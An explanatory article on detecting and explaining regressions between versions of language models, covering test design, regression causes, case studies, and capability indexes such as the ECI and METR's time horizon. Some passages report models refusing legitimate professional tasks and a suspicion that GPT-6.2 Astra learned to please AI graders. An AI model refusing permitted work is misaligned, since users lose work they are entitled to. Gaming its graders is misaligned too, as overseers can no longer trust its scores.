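A customer who could predict negative flips could send the risky requests to the old version and everything else to the new one. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) searched the models' outputs and internal states for a signal that predicts these flips. They tested five main updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks.

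One candidate signal was the new model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives its own answer. Others measured how much the old and new versions disagreed about the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of disagreement helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every task and every update.

Confidence identified negative flips well only among questions the old model had answered correctly, and a customer usually can't know in advance which questions those are. Among those questions on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a randomly chosen negative flip ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen other question 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get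 wrong.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one case this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it also discarded correct answers from the new version. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often don't provide for commercial models. For now, running both versions on the work in question is the more dependable way to find losses.

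### A test before upgrading

Someone deciding whether to upgrade can adapt Xu and Wu's method to a smaller set of tasks. The set should be a random sample of real work, plus any tasks that must not fail. They should fix the tasks and the scoring rules before seeing the new version's results.

A test set limited to tasks that the old version handles well has little room to show gains. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3 answered 187 questions correctly at least 80% of the time, not counting questions that both versions always answered correctly. Llama 3.1 was reliably worse on 105 of these and reliably better on none.

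Testers should run both versions during the same period, with the same prompts, tools and settings. Reusing old results is risky because a company may change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of helpful and harmful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testers should also record the exact version where the company gives one, keep every response, and run the comparison before the company retires the old model.

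The number of runs depends on the size of loss that matters. For one task with a success rate of p and K runs per version,

standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p)/K)

For a task that both versions solve about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their measured success rates is 32 percentage points with five runs per version, 22 with ten and 10 with fifty. With ten runs, an evaluator can detect a drop from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, but can't reliably detect a 20-point loss. Even with fifty, they will miss many losses of that size.

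Cacioli suggests that three runs give adequate reliability, meaning how consistently the runs separate easy questions from hard ones. But three runs aren't enough to judge one task. If the old version succeeds in all three runs and the new one fails in all three, the Fisher test still gives a 10% probability of a difference that extreme by chance.

To save money, a tester can start with ten runs per task and then do more runs of the tasks that seem to have changed. Only the later runs should count towards the verdict on those tasks, because their selection depended partly on luck in the first runs. If even that is too expensive, the tester can compare groups of similar tasks, but has to choose the groups before seeing the results. In Xu and Wu's study, GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA overall but 3.2 points lower on its 57 medical questions.

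The tester should also decide in advance how large a loss has to be to matter. Xu and Wu's 20-point threshold may be sensible for drafting emails but far too high for approving payments. An inconclusive result on an important task doesn't show that the task is safe, so it is a reason for more runs. Comparing the old version with itself, using the same number of runs, shows how many false alarms the procedure produces.

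Testers should count format failures separately. If a loss disappears when scoring is lenient about format, the tester can try a clearer instruction or a more tolerant program, then repeat the test. If neither can change, the tester should use the strict score.

Whether to switch versions depends on how much the gains and losses matter to the customer. On Omni-MATH hard, GPT-5.5 was reliably better at 17 problems and reliably worse at six, and the total score rose by 7.3 points. If the shifts are of similar size and a new failure does twice as much harm as a new success does good, the gains outweigh the losses by 17 to 12. If a failure does three times as much harm, the losses outweigh the gains by 18 to 17, despite the higher total score. If the losses fall mainly on one kind of task, the customer may be able to keep the old version for that work and use the new one for the rest.

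## Explaining why a new version is worse at something

The cause of a regression determines what a customer can do about it. If only the model's default behaviour has changed, an instruction may bring the old behaviour back. If the new version reasons less than before, a higher effort setting may help. But if training has damaged the skill itself, the customer can only keep the old version or find another model.

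### Six possible causes

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it in later stages to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Every stage adjusts the same parameters, so later training can damage a skill the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A skill can also be weaker in a new version without any forgetting, if the developer gave it less attention when training that version.

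Some losses are intentional. A developer may make the model refuse more requests, shorten its reasoning to save money, or try to weaken a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. A model may also keep an ability but stop using it unless asked, for example because it now gives briefer answers by default.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at other skills | Copies of the model trained with more practice at the weak skill do better |
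| Forgetting during later training | Copies saved during training get better at the skill and then worse |
| Deliberate reduction of a risky ability | The developer says so, and the loss is concentrated in that ability |
| Stricter refusals | Transcripts show refusals or blocked requests, and the loss disappears without those tasks |
| Cheaper or shorter reasoning | The new version uses fewer tokens, and the loss shrinks at higher effort |
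| Changed default behaviour | An instruction restores the old performance |

Outsiders can test for refusals, shorter reasoning and changed defaults by reading transcripts or changing the settings. For the other three causes, they depend on the developer, which has the training records but rarely publishes them. The causes can also overlap. A developer that trains a model to be brief is aiming at a new skill, changing a default and cutting costs at once.

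A loss is a trade-off only if the same change also produced a gain. Two successive versions differ in many ways, so a gain on one benchmark and a loss on another may have separate causes. To prove a trade-off, the developer would have to train two copies of the model that differ only in the suspected change and find both the gain and the loss. Outsiders can almost never do this with a commercial model.

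### Web search in Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on most benchmarks in Anthropic's April 2026 results, but its BrowseComp score was lower, at 79.3% compared with 83.7%. This 4.4-point drop is probably more than noise. Anthropic's earlier correction of three answers had changed the score by 0.24 points, so the benchmark must have about 1,250 questions. With that many questions, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, which makes the drop 2.8 standard errors.

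Anthropic said it had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. This doesn't by itself explain the lower BrowseComp score, because BrowseComp tests web search. Reducing cyber abilities could also have weakened search, but Anthropic's statement is not evidence that it did.

A simpler possible explanation is the token limit. Both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did better on BrowseComp with a larger limit, and the same text can take up to 35% more tokens with Opus 4.7. Under the same limit, Opus 4.7 might have room for only 74% as much text (1/1.35), so it could score lower even if it searched just as well. Running Opus 4.7 with a 35% higher limit would test this. If the gap remained, a tester could vary the thinking setting, since Opus 4.6 did better on this benchmark with thinking turned off.

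Until someone runs such tests, we can say that Opus 4.7 did worse on BrowseComp under Anthropic's conditions, but we don't have the evidence to say that Anthropic gave up search performance to improve coding or safety.

### Failures that change in kind

A model can also get worse at one step of a task while getting better at the task as a whole. Bandi and colleagues had an automated judge assign each failure on MCP-Atlas one main cause from a list of 11. These include early termination, where the model stopped before gathering enough evidence, and faulty synthesis, where it gathered the evidence but combined it wrongly.

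Early termination made up 36.3% of the diagnosed failures for Opus 4.6 and only 3.8% for Opus 4.7. Faulty synthesis rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. These percentages are shares of each model's diagnosed failures, so they don't measure how often each type occurred. If a model eliminated one type of failure and nothing else changed, the share of every other type would rise.

Multiplying each share by the model's overall failure rate gives the approximate number of failures per 1,000 tasks:

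| Type of failure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 48 | 84 | 8 |
| Faulty synthesis | 47 | 20 | 52 |
| Poor recovery from tool errors | 31 | 8 | 25 |
| Wrong tool | 27 | 27 | 4 |
| Invented facts | 18 | 5 | 17 |
| All failures, including other types | 302 | 232 | 209 |

Faulty synthesis was therefore more common in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6, by about 32 cases per 1,000 tasks. But it was nearly as common in Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 looks like the exception. Opus 4.6 stopped early far more often than the versions before and after it.

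That may also be why it made so few synthesis errors, since a model that stops early never has to combine its evidence. Opus 4.7 carried on with those tasks, so it may have solved some and failed others at synthesis without being any worse at it. To check, someone would have to give both models the same complete evidence and compare their answers.

OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, early termination fell from 41.4% to 3.6% of failures, while faulty synthesis rose from 11.2% to 19.8%. Bandi and colleagues conclude that the newest models persist through the work but still report or combine their findings incorrectly. For a customer, this can be worse even when there are fewer failures overall, because an obviously unfinished answer is easier to catch than a complete but wrong one.

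### Missing facts in GPT-6.2 Sol's answers

GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper of two models that OpenAI released in November 2026. It scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index but 3 points lower on its Coding Agent Index, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The coding score fell mainly because of a 14-point drop on one component, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA.

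This benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions about how a large piece of software works. In an example from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a mail server tries to deliver a message to a destination that doesn't respond. The model has to give the exact sequence of connection attempts, the length of each timeout, and the log entries that mark the retries and the final failure. It has to run the software as well as read the code to find these.

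Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that an answer passes only if it meets every item in a checklist. The checklists have 1,306 items for 124 questions, or about ten each. If a model meets each of ten items 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the questions. If its success on each item falls to 92.5%, it passes only 46%, so a loss of 2.5 points per item lowers the score by 14 points. In practice, omissions probably cluster in the same answers, which would weaken this effect, but a large drop on the benchmark could still come from a fairly small change in completeness.

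The coding index is the plain average of three benchmarks, so a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA lowers it by 4.7 points. Since the index fell by only 3, the other two benchmarks must have risen by about 5 points combined. The drop didn't affect the general index, because SWE-Atlas-QnA isn't among the components Artificial Analysis (2026) lists for it.

Noise is unlikely to explain the 14-point drop. With one attempt at each of the 124 questions, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be at most 6.4 points, so the drop is at least 2.2 standard errors. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts, which should make the error smaller.

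Artificial Analysis found that the new Sol is more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Training for brevity may explain this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results from both models with fewer output tokens, and says that the writing of Astra, the larger model, has "fewer generic takeaways and less filler". If OpenAI trained Sol to be brief as well, Sol may sometimes omit necessary facts along with filler. That would be a trade-off, because the same brevity would make the model cheaper to use and its answers less complete.

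An outside tester could read the transcripts to see whether Sol found the missing facts and left them out, or never found them. The tester could also repeat the benchmark with an instruction to include every relevant detail. If the score recovered, the cause would be a change in how much detail Sol includes by default. If Sol still missed the facts, shorter investigation or weaker code comprehension would be more likely.

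Other releases have lost points on other parts of the index. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026) in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench, but 4 points lower on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. Its index score was still 7 points higher.

### GPT-5 and the urge to give advice

The best evidence for a changed default comes from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 49 models from eight families in emotional support conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and relationships. GPT-5.5 played the person seeking support, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on each of nine qualities, including advice restraint, which means knowing when not to give advice.

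Advice restraint fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while the overall score fell by only 0.32. If the overall score is a plain average of the nine qualities, this drop accounts for 0.27 of the 0.32. The other eight qualities hardly changed. None of the other five recent version changes in the comparison lowered advice restraint.

Huang and colleagues then told GPT-5 to listen rather than solve the problem. Its score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points, to above what GPT-4.1 scored without the instruction. GPT-5 could therefore still hold back from giving advice but didn't by default, so forgetting is a poor explanation for its lower score without the instruction.

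Another possible cause was extra reasoning, since a model that thinks longer might try harder to solve the person's problem. Huang and colleagues first compared different models and concluded that reasoning does harm. They withdrew that conclusion after turning thinking on and off within each of 11 models, because none got significantly worse with it on. The first comparison couldn't separate the effect of reasoning from the many other differences between models that reason and models that don't.

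The experiment doesn't show why GPT-5's default changed. OpenAI may have rewarded helpful solutions more strongly in training, which might also have made GPT-5 better at practical tasks. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the same training caused both changes.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. When Huang and colleagues used models from three other families to play the person seeking support, the loss ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points. A judge scoring the same replies twice was very consistent, but different judges typically disagreed by about 1.4 points. The judges' scores also agreed only weakly with human ratings. On a set of real support conversations, the rank correlation was about 0.40, and a measure that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15. GPT-5 fairly clearly gave advice more readily than GPT-4.1, but how many people would mind is much less certain.

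### Refusals that count as failures

A refusal scores zero on most benchmarks, just like a wrong answer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects scores on its benchmark of 206 professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, scored 16.4%. Both lost points because safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, blocked some of the tasks.

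Kan and colleagues made a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, to estimate ability without the effect of refusals. They also gave partial credit in that ranking, so a reader can't tell how much of any difference between the two rankings comes from removing the refusals. They consider both rankings defensible, since refusals do hurt a customer who needs help with biology. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because its competitors refused more often.

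Refusals can also move from one part of a product to another. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself declines tasks the old classifiers would have blocked. A tester who counted only the requests blocked by classifiers would wrongly conclude that the new version was more permissive.

A published refusal rate limits how much of a drop in score refusals can explain. In the Coding Agent Index, blocked attempts score zero, so Artificial Analysis reasons that a blocked rate of 2% can have lowered a model's score by at most 2 points. This limit applies only to attempts that end in a refusal. Sometimes the software passes a refused task to another, often weaker, model, whose answer is scored as usual. If that model fails where the original would have succeeded, the refusal has lowered the score without appearing in the blocked rate.

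### Paying for the score

Comparing versions by score alone treats a cheap success and an expensive one as equal. The cost–performance frontier accounts for both score and cost. A model is on the frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money, and a model that isn't on it is a poor buy on that benchmark.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives a simple case. It reports the cost per task of four OpenAI models on the version of its general index then in use:

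| Model | Index score relative to GPT-6.1 Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −5 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −4 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1 | $3.26 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was better and cheaper than the two older Sol models, so neither was on the frontier any longer. GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher than GPT-6.1 Sol at 4.5 times the cost. Of these four models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much the extra point is worth to the customer.

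List prices are a poor guide to these costs because models can use very different numbers of tokens. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both had list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But at max effort, Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens on the index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It had the highest score of any model, 65, but each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes.

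GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 also scores 62 at xhigh, one effort level below max, so it leads only at its most expensive setting. Fable 5.2 at max is still on the frontier, because the highest-scoring model always is, regardless of cost. Few customers would choose it for routine work, and thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends a smaller model, Opus 5.5 at medium effort, for most tasks.

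Cost comparisons, like score comparisons, need matching conditions. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. But as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* points out, Astra ran at xhigh effort and Fable 5.2 at max. The 5% figure therefore compares Astra with the most expensive way to run its competitor, though Astra may well be much cheaper for the same quality. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that a fallback model had handled. A fairer comparison would plot both models at every effort setting, on the same tasks.

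Cost can also affect how much a regression matters. GPT-6.2 Sol scored lower than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index at max effort, yet Artificial Analysis places several of the new version's effort levels on the cost frontier for that index. A customer with a fixed budget might get more working code from the new version, while one who needs complete explanations of existing code might be better off with the old one.

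### When users dislike a model that scores higher

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, but many of its users disliked it. thezvi, whose review collects dozens of their comments, judges that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Every, a media and software company whose 30-person team tests new models on its own work, called the model a step back for writing and said it stopped too soon when building software. None of the staff who tried it switched to it.

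Other users praised it, especially for mathematics. One said it had finished a project after two months of work with Opus 5.5. Several others got good results by having a different model give it narrow tasks and check its output.

We can't tell from these reports how common the problem is. People who post about a model have chosen to do so, they know which model they are using, and they don't give the old and new versions the same tasks. Some reports may describe a product that has since changed. One mathematician, for example, found the model almost unusable because it refused so many requests, but found it good after an update.

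But users can notice faults that benchmarks don't test. Benchmark tasks usually have a definite goal, while users' requests are often vague, so a model that misreads vague requests could still do well on benchmarks. The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra also come from people doing different kinds of work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed with them, saying at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so his statement deserves more weight than another anonymous complaint.

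Kan and colleagues also find OpenAI's new models very unpleasant to work with, but still rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in ability. They argue that most of its critics on social media aren't working on problems hard enough to need it. That may explain why mathematicians like the model more than writers do, but it doesn't address the complaint that the model misunderstands requests, which matters on easy problems too.

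Kan and colleagues blame the regression on too much reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, combined with poor example answers to imitate. thezvi suspects that the model has learned to please AI graders. Either explanation could involve a trade-off, in which the same training raised the model's scores and made it harder to direct. Neither is based on access to OpenAI's training process.

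Benchmarks scored by fixed rules, rather than by a language model, partly test the suspicion that the model only learned to please graders. On one of these, the ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, up from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. A model that had only learned to please graders should not have gained there, so at least some of the improvement is real, though it may also have learned to please them.

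A company that reads such complaints before upgrading can turn them into a test. It can collect vague requests from its staff, give them to both versions, and ask the people who made the requests to choose the better result without knowing which version produced it. It can also count how often they have to correct each version, because a higher benchmark score doesn't account for that extra work.

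## Putting many releases on one scale

One good benchmark may be enough to compare two versions of a model, but few last long enough to compare a dozen releases over several years. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and ARC-AGI-2 saturated in only sixteen months. Testers then move to a harder benchmark, on which older models would score close to zero.

Better design can't fully solve this. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the example of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, it can detect small differences between models near that level but not between much weaker or stronger ones. If the difficulty varies widely, it can compare a wider range of models, but it has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

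A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The score to expect is

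expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. The slope is shallower when the tasks vary more in difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and the first version of ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. On the ECI scale, Claude Opus 4.5 is at 150 and Opus 4.6 at 155, so the formula predicts these scores:

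| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (ECI 150) | 59% | 72% |
| Opus 4.6 (ECI 155) | 68% | 88% |
| Predicted gain in points | 9 | 16 |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same gain in capability is worth nearly twice as many percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 as on WeirdML.

The formula also works in reverse, to turn a score into a distance on the scale:

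C − D = log-odds of the score / α

A common scale lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A, from 2023, took only the old test and scored 50%. Model B, from 2026, took only the new test and also scored 50%. We can't tell from these two scores which model is better.

A third model took both tests and scored 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one. The log-odds of 90% are 2.2, so this model is 22 points above the difficulty of the old test, and therefore 22 points above A. Its score of 10% on the new test puts it 22 points below that test's difficulty, and therefore 22 points below B. So B is 44 points more capable than A.

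With only one linking model, any error in its scores affects the whole comparison. If it had memorised some of the old test's answers and scored 95%, the calculated gap between A and B would be 51 points. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, so that many models link each pair of tests.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best predict the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They didn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't assume that newer models are better.

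The scores determine only relative positions. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double all the distances and halve all the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Since the paper was published, Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single estimate. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

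According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do with IQ. The objection is fair, since equal steps on the scale are equal changes in log-odds on any one benchmark only because the formula defines them that way. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. The ECI is good evidence of which models are ahead, but weaker evidence that equal gains at different points on the scale are equal improvements in capability.

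### What a single number leaves out

Two models with opposite strengths can have the same ECI. Suppose a coding test and an image test have the same difficulty and slope. A model that scores 80% on coding and 40% on images gets the same capability estimate as one that scores 40% on coding and 80% on images, although a programmer should prefer the first.

Ho and colleagues found a milder version of this in real scores. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham separately analyzed nearly the same data and found that, after general capability, the main difference between models was how far they combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern he called "Claudiness".

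Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. The model's mathematics scores are those expected of a model at 160, but it does less well on other benchmarks. These indexes can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than coding, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

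A regression on one benchmark barely changes a model's overall ECI score. Suppose a model scores near 50% on ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. One ECI point is then worth about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. If the model had only one benchmark score, a drop of 10 percentage points would lower its ECI score by 4 points. With the nine other scores unchanged, the same drop lowers it by only about 0.4. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the loss equals about ten days of progress.

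GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has an ECI 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5's, even though Xu and Wu found that it did worse on olympiad mathematics and precise instructions. Both findings can be correct, but a customer who looked only at the index would not know about the losses.

The result also depends on which benchmarks are in the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. They think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

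### Comparing the uncertainty with the step between releases

In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, the width of that interval equals almost six months of progress, so it can obscure the whole difference between one version and the next.

By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's estimate had fallen to 153.1, and its interval had narrowed to between 151.3 and 155.1, or about three months of progress. GPT-5.2 had risen from 152.0 to 153.3, moving from two points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results for other models and benchmarks can change a model's ECI even if its own scores stay the same. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date of the edition, as with a system card.

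Epoch AI's September 2026 data give these values for successive versions of Claude Opus. The last column converts each gain into months of progress at 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Gain | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | +5.0 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
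| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | +1.8 | 1.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | +3.9 | 3.3 |

The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 2.9 standard errors if the errors in the two estimates are independent. This is evidence that Opus 4.6 was a real improvement overall, despite its flat score on SWE-bench Verified. None of the three later steps reaches two standard errors, but together they total 6.6 points, or about 3.3 standard errors.

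The errors aren't fully independent, however, because the strongest models' scores depend on many of the same hard benchmarks. Few models have done well on those benchmarks, so their difficulty is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it. An overestimate would raise the ECI of all the strongest models together, so the gap between two of them may be more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Epoch AI could measure this by calculating the difference between the two models in each of its simulated fits and publishing an interval for it.

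The order of the leaders is much less certain. In the same edition, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161.1 and 162.5, a difference of about five weeks of progress. Each had an interval roughly six points wide. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran from 140.5 to 157.8, more than a year of progress.

The intervals also leave out some kinds of error. Many scores come from outside testers who used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models tested in more ways. Some scores come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

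Ho and colleagues checked for such a bias by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. The first set gave capabilities 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, where the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. A gap that small could easily be chance, but the test used only 19 benchmarks, so it can't rule out a moderate bias.

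### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average the scores. Artificial Analysis does this in its general index, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 covers nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis. Each score counts with a fixed weight:

index = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₉ × score₉

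The weights add up to 1. If all nine were equal, a 10-point loss on one evaluation would lower the index by 1.1 points.

An average is easier to check than the ECI, because a reader can trace any change to particular evaluations. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself, so the conditions are more consistent. But the average doesn't account for difficulty. If two evaluations have the same weight, a percentage point on one that most models pass counts as much as a point on one that almost none can pass.

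An average also doesn't link old tests to new ones. When Artificial Analysis replaces an evaluation, the index starts a new scale. If the best models score 99% on an evaluation that makes up a tenth of the index, and only 30% on a harder replacement, their index scores fall by about 7 points although the models haven't changed.

The index has changed several times within a year. Version 4.0 gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. The top score was 50, down from 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder. For v4.1 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and gave more weight to tasks in which a model works with tools over many steps. One upgrade put a harder banking test in place of the telecom part of τ²-bench, on which Opus 4.6 had already scored 99.3%.

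Even a minor update can change the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that version 4.1.1 in August brought new grader models and an updated banking test, and that scores rose slightly. Claude Opus 5 led that version with 63. On version 4.3, in September, the highest score was 53, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A reader who compared the two lists without checking the version would think the best models had become 10 points worse in a month.

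The same mistake can exaggerate a gain. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which must therefore have scored 57 on the version then in use. Using GPT-6 Astra's September score of 53 instead would make the gain 9 points. A fair comparison takes both scores from the same version of the index, which usually means looking up the older model's current score rather than its launch score.

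### METR's time horizon

Unlike either index, METR's time horizon describes what a model can do. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so it should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The model itself may need much more or much less time.

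METR first has people do the tasks, which mostly involve software. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that people in the original study had up to eight hours and were paid extra for speed or success. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The models then attempt the same tasks.

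Next, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

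Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon rose by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon by only 1.4. The two fitted curves cross at tasks of about 15 minutes, where both models succeed about 91% of the time, so the whole gain is on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. But the intervals are so wide that the difference between the two factors may be noise.

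Horizons also depend on the tasks. When METR introduced a larger task set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11% (METR, 2026). Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old tasks, but only 1.5 times as long on the new ones. As with Artificial Analysis' index, comparisons should use horizons from the same version of the task set.

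### Where the time horizon stops working

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence of how long a task must be before the model usually fails. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its horizon at the time. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

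In the data file, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 11, or about three and a half doublings, while the gain over Opus 4.5 was only 1.3 doublings. Opus 4.6 is probably better at long tasks than its predecessor, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Later models are even harder to measure. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", and considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. A lower bound can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not how much better it is than the previous one.

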